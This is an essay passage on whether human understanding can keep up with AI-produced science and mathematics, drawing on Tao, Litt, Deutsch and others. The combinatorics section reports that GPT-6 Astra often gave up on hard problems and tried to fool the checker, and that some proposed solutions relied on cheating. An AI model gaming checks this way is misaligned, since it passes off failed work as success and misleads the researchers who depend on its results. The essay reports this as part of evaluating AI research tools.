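Much therefore depends on whether AI can connect fields, rather than just know a lot about each. The boldest claim comes from a paper by Jad Nohra, which Downes (2026) summarises in *Measuring Science in Bits, Watts and Lifetimes*. According to that summary, Nohra argues that no one person has been able to know all of science since around 1750, but that one AI can already "know" all of mathematics. Nohra expects the rest of science to follow around 2030, and sees specialisation as a human adaptation that the machine will not need. Nohra concedes that reasoning is the last missing piece, but adds that "it is arriving".

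The quotation marks around "know" matter because absorbing a literature is different from seeing how it fits together. 1750 also seems too early a date for the end of the scientist-philosopher, since Poincaré and Russell both worked more than a century later and neither needed to know all of science.

Smith makes a similar argument about the frontier. A human scientist takes decades to train, whereas an AI system can take in a whole literature very quickly and change direction more easily. Recruiting more people lowers their average ability, but a company can add AI researchers by building more data centres. Smith concludes that AI "just annihilates" the burden of knowledge. That may be true for science as a whole, but a person who wants to understand immunology still has to learn it. Smith also calls the results so far minor and preliminary, and allows that AI may eventually run into diminishing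 returns.

Kohli argues that almost nobody is expert in both genomics and high-energy physics, but that AI is "domain agnostic" and can draw on both. This is plausible, but none of his examples joins fields that far apart. Most are systems that DeepMind built for one kind of problem, such as predicting how proteins fold or controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor. AlphaMissense, which predicts whether a small genetic mutation will cause disease, combines evolutionary evidence with protein structure, but those subjects are closely related. Google's AI co-scientist is more general and proposes hypotheses from the existing literature, but the hypotheses he describes being tested in the laboratory were all in biomedicine.

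Ho proposes a way to measure whether knowledge carries over from one field to another. Researchers train one model on field A and then on field B, train another on B alone with the same computing power, and compare the two on B. In fluid dynamics, models that first learned from simulations of oceans or biological fluids did better on problems in aerodynamics and astrophysics. This is evidence of transfer, but only between closely related fields, because all of these systems are fluids and obey many of the same conservation laws.

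Ho acknowledges that scientific data come in incompatible formats and that there is no accepted measure of how much a model's learning in one discipline helps it in another. Ho also wrote that language models cannot reason from first principles about physical phenomena, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's score of 49 out of 50 on unpublished physics problems. But those problems came as text, and Ho wants a model that can also learn directly from telescopes, medical scanners and other instruments.

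The most important gap for human understanding is in interpretability, the ability to find out what a model has learned. Ho suggests translating parts of a neural network into equations that people can read, but nobody has yet done this for a complete transformer, the design behind most current models. Until someone does, a model could learn what two sciences have in common without any scientist finding out.

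Kohli's account also gives a reason why demand for generalists might survive. Scientists who work with AI agents find that they must specify a problem extremely precisely, or the agent returns a solution that violates an assumption they never wrote down. Kohli therefore expects scientists to become "the architects of questions". Someone who poses a question across two fields has to know the unwritten assumptions of both. Jones likewise suggests that broad innovators may be better at judging which ideas are feasible and worth pursuing. However, an AI system could learn to ask about missing assumptions, so knowing them may protect generalists only for a while.

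### Knowing one's way around

Even if the machine becomes the better generalist at the frontier, a person may not need to be there to think well about how fields fit together. Jones's innovators have to reach the frontier because they earn their living from new ideas. Someone who wants to know how biology bears on ethics, for example, may need to know only the main theories, the evidence for them and where the experts disagree.

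Orientation takes much less effort than reaching the frontier. In Jones's model, the effort depends on breadth times depth, so a person who stops a tenth of the way to the frontier can cover ten times as much of the circle for the same effort. Russell wrote about relativity and quantum theory without having contributed to either, although he had trained as a mathematician and could follow the equations.

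Orientation is clearly enough for some questions. A first-year student's knowledge of thermodynamics and evolution, for example, is enough to see that the evolution of highly ordered organisms does not conflict with the second law. Under that law, disorder never decreases in an isolated system, but the Earth is not isolated. It takes in sunlight and radiates heat into space, and the disorder it exports more than makes up for the order that living things create.

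Whether quantum effects play any special part in thought is a harder question. The answer depends partly on how long delicate quantum states can survive in warm tissue. An oriented person can see why that number matters, but has to trust a specialist or a machine to supply it. Orientation therefore fails when the connection between two fields depends on a technical detail like this one, and works best when it depends on their basic principles.

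People may also mistake a fluent summary for orientation. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, an article in Nature, warns that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. Researchers at the frontier find out fairly quickly when they are wrong, because their experiments or proofs fail. Someone who has read a good explanation of ten fields gets no such correction unless they seek it out, for example by working problems or predicting a result before looking it up. The article also warns that a few methods and viewpoints may crowd out the rest. If most people get their picture of how the sciences fit together from the same few AI systems, they may all have the same blind spots.

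With those qualifications, the reply succeeds against Jones's version of the burden. A person can still be a generalist who understands several fields, though perhaps not one who makes discoveries in all of them.

### Breadth without a job

The second reply is that people can still seek and gain a broad understanding even if nobody needs them to. In Nautilus, Kempes and Krakauer give three examples of pursuits that survived the arrival of better machines. Chess.com passed 150 million members after computers had become far better than any human player. A Bugatti Chiron could cover a marathon in about 12 minutes, but people still watch Sebastian Sawe run one in just under two hours. Seiko's 1969 quartz watch kept better time than any mechanical one and nearly destroyed the Swiss industry, which recovered by making mechanical watches more intricate. They see science, too, as partly a pursuit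 of understanding, whose value does not depend on being first to a useful answer.

One weakness in the comparison is that people will pay to see chess and running contests, or to own a watch they can show off, but few will pay to see someone understand thermodynamics. Kempes and Krakauer accept that usefulness is a good reason to invest in science. If machines provide that usefulness, governments may stop paying for people to train for a decade.

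But there was never much paid work for scientist-philosophers. The rulers of Hanover employed Leibniz for forty years, partly to run their library and write a history of their family. In modern universities, as Hanson complained, organisers tend to pass over people who specialise in the overlap between two fields. A fall in demand for generalists would matter less to people who already did this work mostly for its own sake, and an AI tutor would make it easier for them to continue.

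People are more likely to keep the wish to be generalists than the ability. Kohli recalls the human "computers" who worked out rocket trajectories by hand before digital machines took over. Anyone could still learn to calculate as they did, but hardly anyone does. People mostly acquire difficult skills because some task requires them, and Ho expects AI to take over much of the "digesting materials across different disciplines" that now takes up scientists' time. Scientists also become generalists through that reading, so anyone who still wants to be one will have to keep doing it after their work no longer requires it.

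## The case that mathematicians can keep up by changing how they work

Mathematicians are losing a similar incentive to understand their subject. Proving a hard theorem used to require understanding a good deal of mathematics, so the profession could encourage understanding by rewarding theorems. Now that AI supplies theorems, a mathematician can earn the reward without the understanding. Several prominent mathematicians think people can still keep up, provided the profession starts to reward understanding directly.

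Tao (2026) makes the fullest case for this in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, which began as a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. He asks readers to assume, without arguing the point, that AI will soon manage a reasonable share of research-level tasks at a reasonable cost. That assumption had largely come true by December. He then asks what mathematicians want from their research. Tao expects AI to make them spell out their goals, just as Russell's paradox and Gödel's theorems made them spell out foundations they had taken for granted in the early twentieth century.

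### From open problem to textbook

Tao starts with the simplest goal, solving as many open problems as possible, and revises it whenever he finds a way to meet it and still fail.

Generating proofs without checking them would produce many wrong ones, like the supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians regularly receive by email. The goal therefore has to include verification. Lean helps enormously with this because readers no longer have to rely on the author's reputation or care. A person must still check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Cosme Llópez (2026) notes in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* that some of the formal proofs in OpenAI's October release appear to establish weaker results than the papers do.

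A proof can be verified without anyone understanding it. When Tao was writing in August, a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems already held dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many were probably correct, but there were a substantial number that no expert had volunteered to vouch for, and some submitters had said they weren't qualified to do so themselves. Three months before the Riemann proof appeared, Tao warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that no human understood well enough to explain.

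He therefore adds a third stage, a clear write-up. AI systems spell and format almost perfectly, but they often dwell on trivialities and hurry past the new part of an argument, or even obscure it. They also tend to leave out how the result relates to earlier work. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, had the same complaints in October about OpenAI's proof of it. The conjecture concerns how hard some optimization problems are to solve even approximately. In messages that her husband, Aaronson, published, she said that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and that it relied on earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results didn't rule this out. GPT-6 Astra did help her. When she asked what one central component of the proof guarantees, it put together an answer from claims scattered across the paper.

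In the fourth stage, other mathematicians digest a paper and use it. Even a clear paper contributes little until they do. Authors can speed this up by describing their insights and false starts, whereas the output of AI systems includes little about how they found a proof. Editors and referees also help, mostly without pay or credit. Tao would let software screen out papers with missing attribution or incoherent writing, but he doesn't believe it can replace referees, because the mathematical community itself has to accept the work.

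The last stage is canonicalization, in which mathematicians replace a result's first proof with the right one, state the result in its natural generality and teach it to students. Multiplying out is a good first proof of the theorem about sums of two squares, but the proof through norms belongs in the textbook. Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage.

AI speeds up the first two stages most because a computer can check whether they have succeeded. A model can try thousands of arguments and keep those that Lean accepts. Clarity is harder to test, but Tao expects AI to get much better at writing clearly, and there are signs that he is right. In the second round of First Proof, a test that uses research problems with unpublished solutions, referees judged both correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten problems, they passed at least one solution produced by AI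 models that were publicly available in May. In the last two stages, people learn something and agree on how to teach it, and their learning doesn't speed up at the same rate as computers.

Tao calls the result "proof indigestion". Proofs pile up faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up, and papers faster than referees can read them. Cosme Llópez cites figures showing that, on the preprint server where most mathematicians post their work, the share of mathematics submissions that disclosed a substantive contribution from AI rose from 1.4% to 14.1% between March and 20 August 2026. More honest disclosure could explain some of that increase, but probably not most of a tenfold rise in five months.

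AI's effect on a single mathematician's work is similarly uneven. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take them hours. At that rate, the same work takes two-thirds of the time. If AI had cut some tasks to nothing and left the others unchanged, those tasks would have been only a third of the job. The rest includes thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganising the argument until it is clear. dynomight considers understanding one's own work the bare minimum for "doing math" and accepts that this limits the speed, but expects that people could go a lot faster with a human brain still involved. This is only one person's estimate, but it is encouraging because the gain didn't require giving up understanding. It is unclear whether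 such gains could ever match the growth in machine proofs.

### Why counting theorems used to work

Tao lists several goals of mathematics besides solving problems, including developing theories, understanding the world, training the next generation and creating works of lasting beauty. For a long time these goals went together. Someone who solved a hard problem would often invent a technique, other researchers would take it up, their students would learn it, and eventually somebody would write the textbook. Mathematicians could therefore reward solved problems and trust that this would serve the other goals too.

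Goodhart's law describes how such an arrangement fails. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy, and Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose a department hires whoever has proved the most theorems. As long as proving a theorem requires understanding, the department will hire people who understand mathematics. Once a candidate can get theorems by prompting an AI, the count goes up and the department learns much less from it about the candidate.

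Tao gives two reasons why AI makes this especially likely. First, generative AI is designed to produce output that looks satisfactory, so it is good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. Second, AI companies profit from achievements they can advertise, and these are often the ones mathematicians have used as their measure. The first reason is somewhat weaker when Lean checks the proof, because looking correct is then not enough, but a correct proof can still be a poor explanation.

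In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) argues that theorems were a poor measure of mathematics even before AI. A computer could start from the axioms and apply the rules of deduction forever, proving theorem after theorem regardless of what any of them meant, and nobody would call that mathematics.

Goodhart's law also threatens the remedy. If departments start counting expository papers, people will soon have AI systems write them. Litt also warns against rewarding people for exposition and asking questions just because AI currently seems weaker at both, since the models improve faster than universities change their rules. A reform based on that weakness could be out of date before anyone adopts it. The better reason to reward explanation is that people learn from it, and often the person who explains learns most.

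### Too polished to learn from

Tao thinks AI could polish proofs too much, leaving them "easy to read and hard to learn from", so better AI writing may not solve the third stage completely. When people write a proof, they usually leave traces of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. These show the reader where to slow down. An AI system that polishes the text may remove them along with the typos and clumsy sentences, so that a routine step and a difficult one look equally easy.

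A slick proof that strips of four squares cannot cover a 10-by-10 board would give equal emphasis to the four-colouring and the count of 25 squares. But the colouring is the step that somebody had to think of, while anyone can do the count. A student who doesn't notice this difference will probably be stuck on the next tiling problem.

Tao's own example is the analyst Jean Bourgain, whose papers were notoriously hard to read. Tao reproduces a page from 1991 that he covered with frustrated notes when he was younger. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought them out. This is an anecdote about an exceptionally able reader, and plenty of others presumably gave up. Tao still wants authors to remove the friction that comes from careless writing and keep the friction that comes from the mathematics.

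An author could ask an AI system to mark the hard steps. That might work, but the system would have to identify the steps that are hard for a human reader, which may not be the ones that took it the most work.

### Rules for authors

Tao turns for practical proposals to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which came out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands and is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. The declaration, published on 2 June 2026, makes 23 recommendations for mathematicians, their organisations and funders, and policymakers. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) presented it as rules to stop AI from overpowering humans in mathematics, but the recommendations Tao quotes are milder. Authors should disclose the tools they used, and help reviewers by providing precise references and, where feasible, formal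 proofs. They should look for the people whose ideas made a result possible and credit them, or say openly that they couldn't trace them all. Credit and responsibility should stay with humans.

Tao also wants mathematicians to care less about who solved a problem first and more about exposition, refereeing and canonicalization. His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it with proper attribution. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

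A talk is a good test of understanding because it is harder to fake than a paper. An AI system can write the slides, but the speaker has to explain to experts in the room why the argument works and what would happen without one of its assumptions, and understanding an argument consists of being able to explain these things.

The rule is also close to existing practice. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), recommendations from the mathematics advisory group that OpenAI set up, describes it as a long-standing norm that authors understand their own arguments, check them and take full responsibility for them. It adds that authors regularly give talks on significant work and answer questions about it. The group had asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results, and received more than 600 replies. It also asked the companies to stop testing advanced problems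 on models that outsiders cannot use.

A week later OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, produced by a model of just this kind. According to Aaronson, the advisory group had recommended the release, but people had understood almost none of the proofs by then. Journals and universities can enforce the talk rule, but not on a company that posts results on its own website. Mathematicians also couldn't ignore a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis just because its authors couldn't lecture on it. The rule makes more sense for deciding who gets credit than for deciding what people know.

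### Giving undigested proofs to willing readers

One group of mathematicians has had to decide what to do with machine proofs that its members cannot understand on their own. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 open problems that ask for a simple rule to explain a known pattern. One of the most important problems shows why a proof may not be enough.

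Consider a walk across an n by n grid from the bottom left corner to the top right that moves up or right one cell at a time and never goes below the diagonal. Its area is the number of whole cells between it and the diagonal. Its bounce is calculated from a second route, which starts at the bottom left, goes up until it reaches a point where the walk steps right, then goes right to the diagonal, and repeats. Each upward step of the second route is assigned the number of times that route has already returned to the diagonal, and the bounce is the sum of these numbers.

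On a 3-by-3 grid there are five walks. Their areas and bounces are:

(0, 3), (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 0)

Swapping the two numbers in each pair gives the same list. Mathematicians have proved by algebra that this happens on a grid of any size. But they don't have an explicit rule that turns each walk into a partner with the two numbers swapped, which would show why it happens. Someone could easily cheat by listing the walks with pair (i, j) and those with pair (j, i) and matching them in order, but this assumes the symmetry the rule is supposed to explain. Lean could confirm that such a matching has the required properties, but a mathematician has to judge whether it explains anything.

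Given two hours for each problem, GPT-6 Astra produced nothing that passed the researchers' checks. OpenAI's internal models returned proposed solutions to 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider ten of these solutions genuine, and found that at least four relied on some form of cheating. Astra could reliably recognise cheating when they used it as a judge, but in its own attempts it often gave up on a hard problem and tried to fool the checker. This supports Tao's claim that AI is good at finding ways to satisfy a measure without serving its purpose. The researchers have not yet assessed a proposed rule for swapping area and bounce.

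The genuine solutions are badly written, and four people cannot digest them all. The four also don't want to flood the preprint server with unreadable papers, so they plan to give the material to researchers in the field who want to work on it. Groups would announce which result they are digesting, much as contributors to Mathlib coordinate their work in a public chat. Each group would find out which ideas are new and which come from earlier papers, rewrite the argument, publish it with a note that it builds on an AI discovery, and present it at conferences. Other mathematicians would ideally wait for this before building on a result, so that poorly understood papers don't come to depend on one another.

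The plan gives the readers a reason to take part, because they get the paper and the talks. Cainelli and colleagues want mathematicians to place more value on choosing questions worth pursuing and on turning the answers into shared understanding. They admit they can't control what people do with the documents after release.

Researchers can manage ten solutions in one specialised field. To handle more, they would also need somewhere to keep what they learn. Cosme Llópez points out that each researcher now talks to a private AI agent, and much of what they work out is lost when the session ends. The proposed remedy is software that lets a research group share these conversations and cite any message in them. This would at least save colleagues from separately asking an AI to explain the same lemma, but only an early prototype exists.

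### What mathematicians would do instead

Mathematicians who changed their rewards in this way might still have enough worthwhile work. Litt imagined an extreme case, a library written by superintelligent AI that contains every possible proof. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports Litt's view that mathematicians would be thrilled and start reading. "My job wouldn't even change at all," Litt said, because the job is to try to understand things.

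In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt goes further and argues that there will be more need for human mathematicians than ever. A machine that answers every question does not make anyone understand the answers, and there will be far more answers to understand. He also thinks part of the job is to produce good mathematicians and teach the public, which a library of proofs doesn't do. Litt acknowledges that his argument holds only for people who value human understanding, and he thinks such understanding could plausibly stall if academic mathematics does not adapt.

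In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) advises mathematicians to solve harder problems, arguing that AI had so far succeeded where a tireless search could combine available techniques. His essay appeared on 5 October, a day before OpenAI's release, and later results have weakened this advice. Within seven weeks AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians will struggle to find a much harder problem that they care about as much. Moshkovitz also said that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduces "a completely new bizarre code", which doesn't sound like a combination of available techniques.

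Avigad's other suggestion, to think bigger thoughts, has held up better. His example is Bernhard Riemann, who in 1853 offered his adviser, Carl Friedrich Gauss, three topics for a lecture he had to give to qualify as a teacher. Gauss reportedly chose the one for which Riemann was least prepared. The lecture introduced the general idea of a manifold, a space that one can study from within. Decades later, that idea was essential to Einstein's theory of gravity. The mathematician Felix Klein recalled finding much of the lecture dark and difficult when he was young, though a later generation found it clear. Current AI systems train on whether an attempt eventually succeeds. Such training could not have scored Riemann's choices, because their benefits took decades to arrive and were spread over many fields. This is a limit of one training method. A future system might still have ideas like Riemann's,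 but people would have to decide whether to pursue them.

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) regards that decision as the mathematician's main job. Most true theorems have no practical use, so their importance depends on the value people give them. When proofs become easy to produce, mathematicians should value them differently, just as appraisers would cut the price of gold if somebody invented alchemy. Critics may call this moving the goalposts, and Braverman happily accepts the description. AI can help people explore questions but cannot decide what matters to them.

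Even if that is true, mathematicians still have to digest the results. A person who can't follow a result is in a poor position to judge its importance, and Braverman says that a community is credible only when plenty of its members are actively doing mathematics. He also argues that outsiders should care, because if machines do most of the thinking, society will need many mathematically trained people who can keep humans in charge and won't simply defer to the output. Aaronson gives a more ordinary reason to care, since he expects the October ideas to have some practical uses once mathematicians understand them.

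### Who would want the job?

The profession has long rewarded proving hard theorems over explaining mathematics. Bessis jokes that under its unwritten rules expository work counts negatively and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He quotes the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, who wrote that "exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds." In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, also blames her colleagues. She says that mathematicians made heroes of a few people for their technical skill and long publication lists, gave them ever larger prizes, and were amused or even flattered when a foundation put a dollar price on famous problems.

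Some people also prefer to be first. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) profiles Jacob Tsimerman, who this year won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. He has often found beauty in mathematics, but he most loves solving hard problems before anyone else does. Extra credit for exposition would not give him that. Other mathematicians may enjoy the change. The topologist Freedman, who jokes that he wasn't a great student, says in *Mathematicians* (2026) that AI has made him and his colleagues study harder than they have since school, which suits those who were great students.

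The change could also drive away people the new work would need. Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026) is a letter from a doctoral student who has decided to leave academia. The student says they are leaving because the profession is turning into something they "did not sign up for", not because of job security or AI's superior ability. Better career prospects for people who explain machine proofs would probably not have changed the student's mind.

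Money is another obstacle. Hampshire (2026), in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, argues that universities pay mathematicians to prove theorems and only tolerate their other work, so nobody will pay them to appreciate the work of machines. This argument overlooks how much teaching mathematicians do. Braverman also points out that the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians, so keeping them would cost society little. But the low cost doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay it, and Hampshire is mostly worried about newcomers, who don't have jobs yet.

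Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October to discuss what to change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends new incentives, priority for students and early-career researchers, and publication formats that make room for exposition and databases. It also recommends giving credit to people who take part in large collaborations. Departments could use some of the proposals on hiring and review immediately. The participants recognise that many of the changes may temporarily put more work on faculty, which is a problem because the same people would also be working to understand the machine-made proofs.

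Freedman suggests automating some of the way mathematicians get credit. They would contribute ideas to a shared library, and AI systems would pass those ideas to whoever could use them. The systems could then report how useful each person's ideas had been, even as a score for a tenure committee. The proposal is attractive because it would reward people who contribute an idea without writing a full paper. But once jobs depended on the score, mathematicians would have an incentive to submit whatever raised it, and Goodhart's law would apply again. A committee would learn more by listening to a candidate explain a difficult proof for an hour, though this would take more of its time.

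Borretti, in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, doubts that explaining will remain a human job, because AI will teach better than people and nobody will want to read human explanations of frontier work. If AI does become the better teacher, some mathematicians will lose the career that Tao's reforms would create, but the rest could understand more proofs if they still wanted to learn them.

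## The case that human understanding will fall behind

Even mathematicians who want to learn from AI may be unable to. People give two reasons, which they often confuse. AI systems may produce proofs faster than anyone can study them, or some proofs may be beyond human understanding, however long people study them. More readers and better tools would solve only the first problem.

### More proofs than readers

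A rough calculation shows how soon mathematicians could run out of time to digest new AI results. Suppose experts need three months for each of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 93 person-years in total. If each of the 8,000 American research mathematicians in Braverman's estimate gives a tenth of their time, they supply 400 person-years every six months, over four times what the October results need. But if a release comes every six months with twice as many results each time, the one 18 months after October would need 744 person-years, more than they could supply. Apart from the 372 results and the 8,000 researchers, these figures are only illustrative.

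| Time since first release | New results | Person-years needed | Person-years available | Backlog six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 372 | 93 | 400 | 0 |
| 6 months | 744 | 186 | 400 | 0 |
| 12 months | 1,488 | 372 | 400 | 0 |
| 18 months | 2,976 | 744 | 400 | 344 |
| 24 months | 5,952 | 1,488 | 400 | 1,432 |

Demand passes supply at the third doubling, after eighteen months, and the backlog grows with every release after that.

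The growth rate is the shakiest assumption. The October release had 37 times as many results as OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which came out in August, but two releases on dates chosen by one company don't establish a trend. Important results also arrive between the big releases. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. The conjecture is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from an n-by-n table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of n. Ignoring constants, Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of roughly exp((log n)^(4/3)) and OpenAI's a weaker one of roughly exp((log n)^(5/4)). Specialists now have both proofs to study.

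However, the doubling could not last without a large supply of new problems. The first four releases in the table contain 5,580 results, and OpenAI's model had only about 4,000 problems to try in October. AI systems could invent more problems, but mathematicians would not need to study the answers to those that nobody cares about.

Three months is probably too little for some of the major results, though it may be too much for a minor one. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for a method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists. One of the October papers settles whether there is a method for solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that this 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so a reader has three papers to understand.

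The calculation also treats the 8,000 researchers as interchangeable, although only a few specialists can read any one paper. Suppose ten results in the first release fall in a field that twelve people know well. Digesting them would take 30 expert-months, and the twelve, giving a tenth of their time, would supply 1.2 a month. They would need just over two years, and by then four more releases would have come out. A backlog could therefore start at once in many fields, even while the profession as a whole had plenty of time to spare.

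AI can also help people read. If it cut the time per result from three months to one, demand would pass supply at the fourth doubling instead of the third, giving readers six more months. Cutting the time to a tenth, or finding ten times as many readers by counting other countries, would postpone the problem until three years after the first release. But any one-off improvement only delays the problem, and for readers to keep up indefinitely, the time per result would have to keep falling as fast as the number of results grew. After five years of doubling, a single release would contain about 381,000 results, and the 8,000 researchers could spend about two hours on each, which is enough for a seminar talk but hardly enough to learn to use a new theorem.

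Some of the time it takes to understand an argument may also be impossible to save, because people have to think it through themselves, as dynomight accepts. A theoretical computer scientist gives an example in *Even more on AI and math*, a post on the blog AI Fails. In 2015 the blogger publicised an open problem they had failed to solve. Ryan O'Donnell, a colleague from a different area, gave it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which solved it on the first try in nearly an hour. The proof was more than seven pages long, and the blogger struggled to see the intuition behind it or keep its notation in mind, even though it was in their own research area. They found it easier to prove the result themselves. Their proof is two pages long and shows something slightly stronger, but the effort put them behind on other work.

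So this expert could understand the result, but only by spending a good deal of time on it. The blogger also doubts that they could have found the proof without spending years proving related results, and asks whether they would have put in those years if they could have pressed a button and waited an hour. If students don't put in those years, the supply of expert time will shrink just as demand for it grows. The blogger suggests that doing things properly may take more mathematicians, but thinks academia is unlikely to grow fast enough.

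Mathematicians could also study only the results that matter most, as they have always done with one another's papers. Leech and colleagues report that the October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as most important. Studying those proofs for three months each would take less than 23 person-years. But choosing what to study is difficult, because a reader who judged the October papers by their theorems could miss an idea like Kummer's ideal numbers.

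### Beyond human minds

More time won't help with a proof that people are unable to understand at all. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if none of the mind's ways of forming concepts could lead it to understand that theory. Closure depends on the kind of mind, so people may be able to understand a theory that rats can't. McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We can observe our experiences through introspection and neurons by examining brains, but neither method reveals both. McGinn doubts that people can form the concept that would connect the two, although the connection may involve nothing supernatural.

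The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people might solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. He points out that rats can learn many mazes, but not one in which the right path depends on prime numbers. Practice doesn't help because a rat cannot form the concept of a prime. Chomsky argues that human brains have limits too, since the structure that makes us good at some kinds of thinking makes us bad at others.

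Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), claiming that people can understand anything that has an explanation. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can do any computation that another computer can. Deutsch believes the same of human brains, and he regards understanding an explanation as a kind of computation. Another mind might be faster or remember more, but people can make up for this with paper, machines and patience. If he is right, no alien or AI system could understand an explanation that people never could. According to *David Deutsch’s worldview*, a reader's summary of his ideas, only the laws of nature limit how far human explanation can reach.

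The excerpts in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* include an argument, which Deutsch rejects, that we have no reason to expect our brains to understand neutrinos or quasars because our senses cannot detect them. Physicists understand neutrinos quite well, though, because they had a theory of them and built detectors to test it.

Deutsch's argument also has a gap. With enough paper, a person could carry out every step by which Lean checks a proof. That person would learn that the theorem is true but not why, so carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding. Deutsch therefore needs the further claim that people can acquire any concept another mind uses to make sense of the steps.

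McGinn and Chomsky have no test that distinguishes a closed question from one that nobody has answered yet. Mathematicians are also in a much better position than the rat, because they can state the Riemann hypothesis and know the rules that justify each line of the Lean proof. If something in the proof is closed to them, it must be an idea that connects the lines.

Neither view settles whether a person can understand a given proof within a lifetime. McGinn's doesn't determine which truths are closed to us, and people might understand every theorem even if they never explain consciousness. Deutsch's sets no time limit. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) calls 1,000 elementary steps an hour a generous reading speed. At that speed, a proof of a billion steps takes a million hours to read, or 500 years of full-time work, even if every step is easy.

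Nobody has to read a proof in that form, though. Yu and Jia's own example is Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal balls. It takes a few hundred pages in print but about half a million lines in a formal language, which expand into hundreds of millions of elementary steps. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, yet number theorists have understood the human proof since the 1990s. The length of the Riemann proof in Lean therefore doesn't show that people can't understand it. The written versions are more worrying, because 250,000 pages would take 50 years to read at 20 pages a day, 250 days a year. Whether people can understand the proof therefore depends largely on whether it has a much shorter explanation.

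AI systems might also rely on concepts that people lack. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language models may use internal distinctions with no adequate human counterpart. Researchers could locate such a distinction and measure the effects of changing it without being able to say what it means. That would be different from an idea that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they see it.

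Part of Pierucci and colleagues' case is a mathematical argument that some properties of an idealised model with infinitely many internal states have no description. Such a model has more possible properties than there are whole numbers, while there are only as many finite descriptions as whole numbers. This is correct, but the same reasoning shows that most sets of whole numbers have no description, and this has not prevented progress in number theory. The argument also doesn't show that any model uses such a property, which they accept is a question for experiment.

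Even if models do think with such concepts, a concept used to find a Lean proof might not appear anywhere in it, although the proof has to spell out its definitions and steps. Readers would then have the problem Poincaré described. They could follow every inference without seeing why the inferences come in that order.

The strangest idea in the October release looks easier to learn than this. Moshkovitz called the code in the Unique Games proof "alien craziness" in her messages to Aaronson, but she added that there was a lot to learn "from the aliens", and GPT-6 Astra was already helping her with the paper.

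### Accepting results that nobody can follow

The blogger at AI Fails suspects that because AI systems are good at checking proofs, people will accept many they don't understand, if only for lack of time. Yu and Jia warned in 2025 that mathematicians might end up rubber-stamping lists of machine proofs.

Yu and Jia's remedy is to require that every proof have a version each reader can afford. A reader a has a budget β(a) for time and effort, and will tolerate a loss of meaning up to δ(a). For every proof P, there must be a simplified version P′ that the reader can verify, with:

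Cost(P′) ≤ β(a) and D(P, P′) ≤ δ(a)

D measures how far the meaning of P′ departs from that of P. Yu and Jia admit that nobody has a standard way to measure this. They also suggest replacing the deeper parts of a proof with cryptographic hashes, short codes that let a reader confirm that nobody has changed the missing steps. Hashes don't help a reader understand those steps, so the proposal describes what readers need without showing how to provide it. Yu and Jia concede that some proofs may have no suitable version. If so, people would be able to understand only part of mathematics.

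In Ted Chiang's one-page science-fiction story "Catching crumbs from the table" (*Nature*, 2000), genetically altered "metahumans" do all the original research and share it through a neural link that ordinary brains cannot use. Journals for humans print translations that puzzle even their most brilliant readers, and nobody has sent the narrator's journal any original research for 25 years. The remaining human scientists interpret metahuman work. Some decipher the translations, and others take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work. A few study a collider under the Gobi Desert from a distance, using a neutrino detector that metahumans built and that no human understands either.

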